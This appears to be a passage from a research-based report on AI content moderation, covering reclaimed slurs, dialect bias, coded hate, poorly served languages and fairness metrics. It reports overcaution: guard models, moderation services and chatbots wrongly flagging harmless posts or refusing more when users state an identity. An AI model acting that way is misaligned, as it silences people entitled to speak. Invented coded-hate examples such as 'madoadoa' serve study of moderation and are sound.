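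The kappa figures deserve less confidence than the results for WildGuard because the annotators had to assume an insider author, while the basic prompt left the author's identity open. A model that reasonably assumed the author was an outsider would therefore have scored lower. Only the longer prompt, which added definitions, told the models to assume an insider author.

The other reason is that the annotators disagreed among themselves. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. Alpha for whether the slur was reclaimed at all was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The last figure means that Black annotators agreed about the n-word no more than chance would predict. A majority vote among people who agree so little is an unreliable standard, and no model could match it consistently.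 The models' scores fall in the same order as the annotators' agreement, so the especially poor result on the n-word may come largely from the labels.

Separate evidence that software treats Black users' speech badly doesn't depend on a majority vote. Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech if an insider had written it, and then if an outsider had. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when the annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined an insider. Perspective gave all 100 posts with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, in effect treating every author as an outsider. The pattern was reversed for the b-word, perhaps because that word is now so common in ordinary speech.

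### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang's longer prompt defined both uses, describing a reclaimed slur as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. This prompt moved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' judgments and moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away.

The longer prompt, which included definitions, changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in the explanations. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. The models also stopped mentioning details such as emoji and an affectionate tone, which they had noted without the definitions. A moderator who read the new explanations might think the model had understood the difference between reclaimed and derogatory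 uses, when it had mostly repeated the instructions.

ShieldGemma seems to be the successful case, since its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model gives each post a probability of breaking the policy, and they counted anything above 0.5 as derogatory.

An invented example shows how F1 can rise without any better understanding. Suppose three reclaimed posts score 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, and two derogatory posts score 0.52 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the model recognises only one of the three reclaimed posts. Now subtract 0.12 from every score:

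| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.28, 0.43, 0.48 |
| Derogatory posts | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.58 |
| Reclaimed posts recognised | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Derogatory posts let through | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| F1 for "reclaimed" | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The model ranks the five posts in the same order as before, so it is no better at telling them apart. It has only become more lenient, which raises F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed. On the real data, a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score.

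ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 on reclaimed posts and 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift, which slightly overstates it, since scores on reclaimed posts fell about twice as much. But the falls were nearly the same for the n-word, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word, scores fell more on derogatory posts. A platform could have got most of the benefit by raising its threshold, and it would have missed about as much abuse.

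### Newer models

Most of the models in this test are from 2024, and six of the eight are small, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Newer evidence is patchy.

In the English part of MultiPRIDE, held in February 2026, the winning system combined Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model from late 2025, with a database of reclaimed terms. It scored 0.64 on macro-F1, while a system that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.48. The labels are again part of the problem, because agreement between annotators was low on the English posts. For example, they labelled one post as reclaimed even though its author claims to use a slur for trans people only when talking about car repairs.

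The best Italian systems scored about 0.90, but their task was easier because the scrambled spellings "forcio", "forci" and "forcia", from the slur "frocio", appeared only in reclaimed posts. A system could score well by memorising them. HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPRIDE*, also found that the best threshold varied significantly between the three languages, so a platform with a single threshold will be too strict in some and too lenient in others.

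Guard models from 2025 still struggle with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a small version of Qwen3Guard on HateCheck, and it flagged 52% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. In the original 2021 test, four systems got between 60% and 82% of these wrong, so there has been some progress. On harmless English sentences that look like hate, including those with reclaimed slurs, a larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26%, compared with 41% for the small one. The three authors work for or advise a company that sells a rival approach to detecting harm. Like WildGuard, Qwen3Guard was built for chatbots.

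Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled 421 HateCheck templates with the names of seven groups, so that only the group changed between versions. On the full HateCheck collection, language models had seemed to wrongly flag harmless posts about some groups more than others. Most of that difference disappeared on the matched sentences. It had come from the models' mistakes on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

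GPT-6 Sol's excellent overall score on HateCheck from October 2026 doesn't show how well it handles reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has only 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, so Sol could in principle have failed on nearly all of them and still got that score. That is unlikely, given how well it did on everything else, but a platform should ask for Sol's score on those sentences before relying on the overall one.

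### Dialect

A model can classify a post as offensive even if it contains no slur. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, has its own grammar and vocabulary. In the invented post "He be playing too much", "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means roughly that he is always joking around. Someone who doesn't know the dialect may read it as careless or aggressive.

The classic study is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019). According to Sabadin and colleagues, it found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets. Models trained on those labels learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American.

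Sap's team also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. So some of the bias came from annotators who misread the tweets, and the models learned these mistakes from their labels. In the same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

A 2022 follow-up by Sap's team found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on their labels would be more likely to remove Black users' ordinary posts and to leave up abuse aimed at them.

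The problem extends beyond race. A 2021 study of tweets by well-known American drag queens found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a friendly way to practise coping with hostility, and the service scored these as real insults.

The old classifiers still have the problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times higher for African American English than for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. These ratios compare average scores and don't measure how many posts a platform would remove. If the average scores were 0.05 and 0.09, a platform with a threshold of 0.9 might remove hardly any posts in either dialect. Ghimire presents an interactive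 tool that lets people move the threshold, and argues that the choice of threshold turns a biased score into discrimination.

It is less clear whether large language models do the same when they judge posts. A model that follows a written policy doesn't have to be trained on Sap's mislabelled tweets, but it can pick up the bias in other ways. For example, if Meta's reviewers misread a dialect, models trained on their decisions may make the same mistakes.

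*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews further problems that arise earlier in training. One study estimated that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Another tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them about 4% less accurate on average with text in the dialect. Valentin Hofmann's team found that language models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly, but judged people who wrote in the dialect negatively.

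Haq and Saldías's own experiment tested chatbots' answers, not moderation. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, more than 2,000 writing tasks on race, gender, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated "I'm Black Male" in standard English, and in others the user wrote in African American English without stating an identity. The statement made the models refuse more often. Surprisingly, the dialect cut refusals to almost nothing, though the answers were more negative in tone.

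The researchers represented the dialect with only a line of instructions, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and drafted it with help from a language model. Real users would write differently, and a chatbot refusing to answer isn't the same as a moderator removing a post. Even so, the result suggests a risk in telling a model who is speaking. If a platform adds "the author is Black" to a prompt to protect a reclaimed slur, the model might treat that statement as a reason for caution. To find out, the platform would have to test the statement on posts that contain no slur.

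## Coded hate and hate in poorly served languages

A system that reacts to offensive words wrongly flags people who quote or reclaim them, and misses hateful posts that contain none. *Coded hate*, also called implicit hate, avoids slurs and open abuse and relies on hints, stereotypes, irony or signals that only some readers recognise. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence names no race and contains no rude word, but its meaning is obvious.

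### Three posts without a slur

Most coded hate is harder to read than that. Take an invented post on a housing forum:

> Serious question, has anyone here ever had a Jewish landlord who lowered the rent?

The wording is polite and the sentence makes no claim. To see the problem, a reader has to know the old stereotype that Jews are greedy and notice that the question alludes to it. The question would only be odd if it said "left-handed" instead of "Jewish". People have written about this stereotype in English for centuries, so a large language model's training data probably contains many examples of it, and the model should do much better here than a list of banned words.

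In-group signals are harder to judge because their meaning may be only a few weeks old. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts who work on harmful content or language tools in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One expert described how people spreading hatred around Kenya's 2022 election took over the phrase "sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do") from a popular song. A model trained before the election would have learned only the phrase's meaning in the song. Someone who posts the phrase may be spreading hatred or may just like the song. To tell which, a moderator needs to know that the phrase has a second meaning, who uses it that way, and probably what else the account has posted.

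Other words are hostile only in a particular place. In Swahili, "madoadoa" means spots. Around Kenya's 2007 election, people used it to stir up hatred and violence against members of other ethnic groups. Here is another invented post:

> We have to get the madoadoa out before Sunday.

A Swahili post about getting rid of stains could be a parent's remark about a school shirt or, in a Kenyan town during ethnic violence, a call to drive out the neighbours. Judging it correctly requires knowledge of Swahili, the history of the word for "stains", and where and when the person wrote the post. A platform that sends the model only the text leaves out the place and time.

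In India, people use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that his or her team labelled such posts with help from feminist activists, experts on gender and survivors of harassment. Labellers without that knowledge would probably have marked the posts as harmless, and a model trained on their labels would probably do the same.

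### Group names as a warning sign

If a model misses the post about landlords, its developer could make it more likely to flag posts that name targeted groups. Those names appear often in hateful posts, but far more often in harmless ones.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 posts mention Muslims, and 20 of those are coded hate. Another 10 posts attack Muslims without naming them, for instance with the word "shuttlecock". If the platform flags every post that mentions Muslims, it catches 20 of the 30 hateful posts, misses the 10 that don't name the group, and wrongly flags 380 others, including Eid greetings and news reports. Few real systems are this crude, but any system that gives group names extra weight makes both kinds of error to some degree.

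In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They measured how much each word added to a service's score, and swapped one group's name for another in otherwise identical neutral sentences. The scores often depended on words such as "black". All five services let through too much coded hate, especially against LGBTQ people, and flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the most extreme case, one of Google's services received 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and labelled 385 as toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

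### The AutoMod audit

Outsiders seldom test moderation on a live platform, partly because they would have to post hate where other users could see it. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat, on streams that only they could see. One program posted messages to the chat, a second recorded the messages that appeared, and a third recorded those that Twitch's AutoMod held back.

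Twitch streamers use AutoMod to filter their chat. They choose which kinds of content to filter and how strictly, and AutoMod holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning but has not disclosed its design, so the audit is evidence about automated moderation in general, not about large language models in particular.

The team sent more than 107,000 English comments from four research datasets, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting:

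| Dataset | Hateful messages held back | Harmless messages held back |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate (written to fool a classifier) | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC (real social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly coded) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (coded hate from Twitter) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% of those from the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it held back hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its decisions there were no better than chance. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words.

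To test how far blocking depended on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, checked by hand that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then held back all 110. The edited messages were openly abusive and it was right to hold them back, but the originals had attacked the same people in the same way.

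Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive terms that are not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. Twitch's filter, AutoMod, held back 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Each sentence was built around a word likely to trigger the filter, so the rate for ordinary chat would be much lower. But a streamer who covers sexual health or racism would use such words regularly.

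Stricter settings barely helped AutoMod catch coded hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3% of hateful messages at its most lenient active setting and 6.4% at its strictest. AutoMod also seems to judge each message separately. It held back 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when harmless messages were mixed in. A message whose hateful meaning depends on the previous one would therefore probably get through.

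The team gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. The published scores imply that the models also wrongly flagged between a fifth and a little over a third of the harmless messages, compared with about a sixth for AutoMod. The two models with the fewest false positives still caught roughly three-quarters of the hateful messages.

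So a language model could catch about three times as much of this hate as AutoMod with only slightly more false positives, but a 20% false positive rate is still far too high for a chat in which nearly every message is harmless. The test may also overstate the models' accuracy, because they could have seen these public datasets in training. Some of the labels are doubtful too, since the team chose the ToxiGen messages partly by another classifier's score.

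### Why other languages are harder

A language model learns what words suggest from its training text, and far less text is available in most languages than in English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models did better in English than in African languages on general tasks such as translation. Results were better in languages with more available data, with Zulu and Hausa in the middle and Wolof among the weakest. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, found a similar gap in a guard model for chatbots, even though the model had been trained on both English and African-language examples.

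The way models split up text adds to the problem. A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are usually strings of letters common in its training data. This works well for English, but Quechua, spoken in the Andes, builds long words from several meaningful parts. For example, "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely speak") combines "rima" (speak), "nqa" (the future) and "kuma" (emphasis). A model that has seen little Quechua may cut the word in the wrong places and lose the parts that carry its meaning. A linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly with a method based on Quechua grammar.

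Older systems often reduce each word to its root before judging a post, which can remove the offence. The Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, can become the root for "sprout", which the system ignores.

Many people also mix languages in one sentence, or type Tamil or Hindi in Latin letters. Software often mistakes this writing for English. One industry practitioner said these errors undermined their company's efforts to send posts to moderators who could read them.

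Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, measured the effect of mixing languages. They took 3,017 English test posts and used software to produce a version of each in mixed Tamil and English. They then ran both versions through a small, older language model that they had trained on English posts. Depending on its score, each post was allowed, flagged or sent to a person:

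| | English | Mixed Tamil and English |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| All posts sent to a person | 13.8% | 29.7% |

The decision changed for 26.5% of posts, but less hate got through, probably because of the thresholds. The system allowed a post only if it scored below 0.031 out of 1, and the model presumably gave such low scores less often to unfamiliar writing. More of the hateful posts were therefore flagged or sent to human reviewers. This protects users only if the platform employs enough people who read Tamil. With a higher threshold for allowing posts, many of the same doubtful cases could have been allowed without review. Results were worse overall for posts entirely in Tamil.

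Developers often use machine translation to make up for missing data. Some guard models are now advertised as covering many languages (119 for Qwen3Guard), but Sabadin and colleagues point out that much of their multilingual training data is safety data translated from English. A model trained on this data can learn Swahili translations of what English-speaking bigots say without ever encountering "madoadoa" as an insult. Translating each post into English before judging it has a similar flaw, because the translator would turn "madoadoa" into "spots".

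The translations may be outdated too. Kenyan researchers complained to Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate tends to use old forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, instead of current ones. Quechua researchers said that technology companies rely on old Bible translations.

Even a widely spoken language can have poorly served dialects. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, collected 24,051 chatbot prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. An Arabic model they trained for the task scored a macro-F1 of 0.95 at telling safe from unsafe prompts, far ahead of leading general-purpose models given only instructions. The trained model presumably had an advantage because it had learned from the same collection, and results on chatbot prompts may not carry over to social media posts. Still, labelled local examples seem to have helped more than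 a bigger model did. Results also differed widely between varieties, and were worse for Algerian and Moroccan Arabic than for varieties with more data.

### What it means to cover a language

Meta said in its March announcement that its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. It also said the new systems can adapt to regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. If they do this reliably, they should catch "madoadoa" and "sipangwi".

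The 98% figure is a share of people, many of whom speak more than one language. Someone who speaks both Quechua and Spanish counts as covered if the system handles Spanish, even if they post in Quechua. Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the announcement included no error rates by language.

According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. They complained mainly about posts that the systems wrongly removed, so their accounts are only indirect evidence about missed hate. Meta's claim that its systems make fewer mistakes than people rests on an average. Small languages contribute so few of the posts that this average could improve while results in one of them got worse.

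Independent tests give reason for doubt, though none included Meta's systems. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems, from a simple word list to two current guard models, on matched hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. They measured AUC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50%. They compared each result with the accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same sentences.

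Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did worse than the native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst served languages grew as the systems improved. Meta's models are probably stronger than these five, but the result is a reason not to assume that general progress reaches every language.

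Lowering the threshold doesn't help a system that is near chance, because it flags harmless posts at about the same rate as hateful ones. Raising the threshold can make the system look fair when it isn't. If it flags almost nothing in Arabic, it will produce few false positives there, and a report that counts only false positives could rank Arabic as the best-treated language.

Posts in many languages get very little human review, and a model's performance in those languages should be compared with that. One practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Even a mediocre model might judge such posts better than moderators who can't understand them.

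A model may also do better if the platform supplies the local knowledge it lacks. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 people from the Hindu and Chakma minorities in Bangladesh, who collected 132 hurtful statements and explained what was wrong with each. When GPT-4 responds to a new statement, the team's software looks up relevant explanations and adds them to the prompt. The team found the resulting feedback more accurate about the local context, although only two experts checked the facts and only 15 people rated its usefulness.

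Most of the 132 statements are insensitive, for example about minority customs, rather than openly hateful, and many platforms would allow them. But a platform could use the same method for coded hate, and add a new code word in a day without retraining the model. The platform would have to keep paying people in each community to maintain the collection, which would reduce the savings from automation.

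### What missed hate does to the people it targets

In Sri Lanka in 2018, anti-Muslim posts spread on Facebook as mobs attacked Muslims. Three people died, 20 were hurt and the attackers destroyed 232 homes, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by a network that campaigns for internet rights. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Local groups said Facebook had largely ignored their reports of inflammatory posts. A consultancy hired by Facebook later found that the company had only two reviewers for content in Sinhala, the language of those posts. Facebook apologised two years after the riots.

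In Myanmar in 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled a military campaign. The following year, Reuters found at least 1,000 posts in Burmese on Facebook that attacked Rohingya or other Muslims. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's systems failed to deal properly with posts against Tigrayans while its algorithms spread them further.

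Nobody can say how many of these deaths and expulsions would have happened without the posts, since soldiers, politicians and older conflicts also drove the violence. Much of the hate was open rather than coded, and moderation failed partly because too few staff could read it. These events happened before Meta gave language models a large part of its reviewing, so they show the harm that missed hate can contribute to, but not how often today's models miss it.

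Better language coverage would not fix every failure. In 2024, investigators sent Meta 22 test advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that insulted Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14, then three more after small changes that left the message intact, according to APC.

Hate that moderation misses also affects people who never face a mob. The Pakistani journalist Asma Shirazi has faced sexualised smear campaigns and threats of rape and death, and according to APC, abusive posts in Urdu often stay up after users report them. Research reviewed by Das and colleagues found that religious minorities in Bangladesh often keep quiet online, or adapt what they write to suit the majority, because they fear isolation. Unlike mistaken removals, posts that people were too afraid to write leave no record for a platform to count.

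## When error rates differ between groups

The mistakes described so far affect different people. A model may wrongly remove posts by Black users and miss abuse aimed at Kenyans. A detection system is biased if it makes more mistakes on posts connected with one group than with another. But a group can be connected with a post in several ways, and people disagree about which mistakes to compare.

### Authors, subjects and targets

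A group's members may write a post, be its subject, or be its target. A system can treat the group fairly in one of these roles and unfairly in another.

A model can treat Black people fairly as the subjects and targets of posts but unfairly as authors. For example, it might give "Being Black is fun" and "Being white is fun" the same score and catch racist abuse as reliably as any other kind, but remove "He be playing too much" because it misreads the dialect. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, describes an audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English.

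False positives mainly hurt authors, whose posts are removed, while false negatives mainly hurt the targets of hateful posts that stay up. A group that posts are about can suffer from both errors. For example, harmless and hateful posts about Muslims share many words. If users complain that a platform removes too many harmless posts about Muslims, the platform could be more lenient with every post that mentions them, but this would leave up more hateful posts as well as more harmless ones.

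Most audits measure how systems treat posts that discuss or target a group, because researchers can usually see which group a text names but seldom who wrote it. A good result in such an audit is therefore no evidence that the system is fair to posts written by members of that group.

### What equal treatment could mean

One definition of fairness requires equal false positive rates. In the notation below, P(X | Y) means the share of Y that is also X:

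> P(judged a violation | permitted, group A) = P(judged a violation | permitted, group B)

Another requires equal false negative rates:

> P(judged permitted | violation, group A) = P(judged permitted | violation, group B)

In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues say that a system meeting both conditions has "equality of odds," a standard they credit to Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

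The *counterfactual test* compares two versions of a sentence that differ only in the name of the group. For systems that return a score, Hartmann's team calculated:

> gap = score with the majority group's name − score with the minority group's name

A negative gap means the sentence scored as more hateful when it named the minority group. Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42, a gap of −0.06. "Being white is fun" scored 0.33 and "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, a gap of +0.12.

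The counterfactual test isolates the effect of the group's name, whereas error rates also reflect everything else that differs between posts about two groups. But the test works only if both versions mean the same thing. The question about a Jewish landlord who lowered the rent alludes to a stereotype, and the same question about a left-handed landlord doesn't, so a good model should score them differently. If a developer trained a model to pass every possible swap, it would learn to miss coded hate.

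The two kinds of measure correspond loosely to the distinction in human rights law between direct and indirect discrimination. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, expects moderation by language models to cause both. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice looks neutral but harms one group more without an objective justification. A model that ignores group names would pass the counterfactual test but could still discriminate indirectly by removing posts in a dialect.

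### A worked example

Suppose two groups of authors write 10,000 posts each, and 500 posts in each group, or 5%, break the rules. A system catches 90% of the violations in both groups. Its false positive rate is 2% for group A and 6% for group B. The last column shows what might happen if the platform raised the threshold for group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
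| Violations caught | 450 | 450 | 350 |
| Violations left up | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Permitted posts removed | 190 | 570 | 190 |
| Precision | 70% | 44% | 65% |

At the original threshold, the system misses the same share of violations in both groups, but it removes three times as many permitted posts from group B as from group A. More than half of the removals in group B are mistakes.

The higher threshold cuts group B's false positive rate to 2%. I assume it also cuts the share of violations caught to 70%, a figure that does not come from a real system. The platform then makes 380 fewer wrongful removals and leaves up 100 more violations. If members of group B mostly talk to each other, they will also receive much of that extra abuse. The platform would also need to know who belongs to group B.

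The platform could instead lower the threshold for group A until its false positive rate also reached 6%. This would equalize the rates by removing 380 more of group A's permitted posts, so equal error rates are not necessarily good. Neither change fixes the underlying problem, which is that the system is worse at telling group B's permitted posts from its violations.

Equal error rates can also leave groups unequally protected if the platform employs too few people to act on what the system finds. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimated that, at the staffing levels platforms report, reviewers could meaningfully reduce exposure to hateful tweets in English, French and German, but that tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would remain "effectively unmoderated".

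### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

In the worked example, both groups broke the rules equally often. When prevalence differs, a platform generally can't have equal error rates and equal precision at the same time. If p is the prevalence, c the share of violations caught and f the false positive rate, then:

> precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a system catches 90% of violations and has a 2% false positive rate on posts about each of two religions. One religion attracts more hate, so 10% of the posts about it are violations, compared with 5% for the other. For every 10,000 posts about the less hated religion, the system removes 450 violations and 190 permitted posts, for a precision of 70%. For the more hated religion, it removes 900 violations and 180 permitted posts, for a precision of 83%.

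To lower the 83% to 70% while still catching 90% of violations, the system would have to remove 380 permitted posts about the more hated religion instead of 180. Its false positive rate on those posts would rise to 4.2%, more than double the rate for the other religion. For a system that catches some violations, the conflict disappears only if prevalence is the same for both groups or the system never removes a permitted post.

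The false positive rate is a better measure of wrongful removals than precision, because it is the risk that a post that breaks no rule will be removed. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, can look good for a group simply because the group receives a lot of abuse. If harmless posts about two religions face the same risk of removal but one religion receives more abuse, a company that published only precision would appear to treat that religion better.

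The company usually chooses between these measures. Wisniak objects to technical "debiasing" partly because it lets service providers decide what counts as discrimination and what to do about it. She also doubts that any platform could work out which groups need protection, and who belongs to them, in every country and language.

### Five commercial services, four sets of posts

Two of the five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues belong to Google: its general moderation service, listed below as "Google", and Perspective. The team's four English test sets differ in how openly people express hate. ToxiGen and SBIC, which also appeared in the Twitch audit, contain much of it in coded form. Civil Comments has longer comments from news sites, and HateXplain has short posts with a lot of open abuse. Each cell gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in per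 cent:

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 |

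OpenAI's service tended to miss coded hate, but with open hate it more often flagged harmless posts. On ToxiGen, which contains coded hate, it missed 33.2% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. On HateXplain, where the hate is more open, it missed 8.9% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 41.1% of harmless ones. The difference in miss rates may be even larger, because the 33.2% is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and the reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that the service missed about 54% of them.

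This contrast can produce unequal treatment even if a service ignores group names. If people attack one group mostly through hints and another mostly through slurs, the service will miss more of the hate against the first group.

Some of the missed hate was due to the thresholds. OpenAI's AUC on ToxiGen was 87%, so the service often ranked the texts correctly, but its threshold was too high to catch the coded hate. A platform that used the scores with a lower threshold would catch more of it, but would also produce more false positives on posts like those in HateXplain.

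To compare groups, the team used a *pinned* AUC, in which half of the test posts concern the group and half are a random sample of the whole dataset. They concluded that the services were most accurate on posts about women and less accurate on posts about LGBTQ, disabled and Jewish people. On ToxiGen, Google's service scored 41% for disabled people and 49% for Jewish people, which is no better than guessing. Most services also missed much of the hate against disabled people.

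But the order of the groups depends heavily on the test set. OpenAI's service had its lowest result for LGBTQ people in Civil Comments, at 72%, but its highest for them in HateXplain, at 95%. On ToxiGen, its lowest result was for women. A claim that a service is biased against a group is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the posts used to test it.

In the counterfactual test, which used about 35,000 pairs of sentences, terms for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service, and the word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. Amazon's service, one of the most accurate overall, had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms. OpenAI's had the least bias across groups.

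Terms for Latino people tended to score lower than "white". Lower scores can help hate against Latino people get through, even though they may look like good treatment. The team found that some services did miss a lot of hate against Latino and Asian people.

A model could learn such associations from HateXplain itself. Of the dataset's sentences containing one particular neutral term for Muslims that the team swapped, 97% were hateful, so a model could label nearly all of them correctly from the term alone.

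The counterfactual test alone can miss high error rates for a group. Google's service had very high false positive rates on posts about Muslims, yet swapping the group's name revealed no large bias. Other words that often appear in those posts may have caused the mistakes.

### An audit that included majority groups

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five systems: Perspective, the moderation services from Google and OpenAI, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They tested them on nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, people of other religions, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people. Unlike many audits, theirs included majority groups.

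The researchers wanted to know whether filters on AI writing tools block legitimate stories, so they looked only at false positives. They collected about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers or younger children. For systems that return a yes-or-no verdict, they defined:

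> speech suppression = false positive rate on texts about a group / false positive rate on all texts

A value of 2 means the system wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group at twice the overall rate. For systems that return scores, the team compared median scores on acceptable texts instead.

Most groups, including men and white people, had values above 1 on most systems, but texts about straight people and Christians mostly did not. Among the comments, texts about white people had the worst result for both Llama Guard (2.33) and Claude (1.97). Among the longer texts, those about men had the worst result for OpenAI's verdicts (5.05) and for Claude (2.96). After the team adjusted for features such as length, texts about non-Christian religions had worse results on all five systems.

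A large ratio can come from a small overall rate. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts, so its ratio of 5.05 puts the rate for acceptable longer texts about men at roughly 15%. Claude flagged about 25% of those texts.

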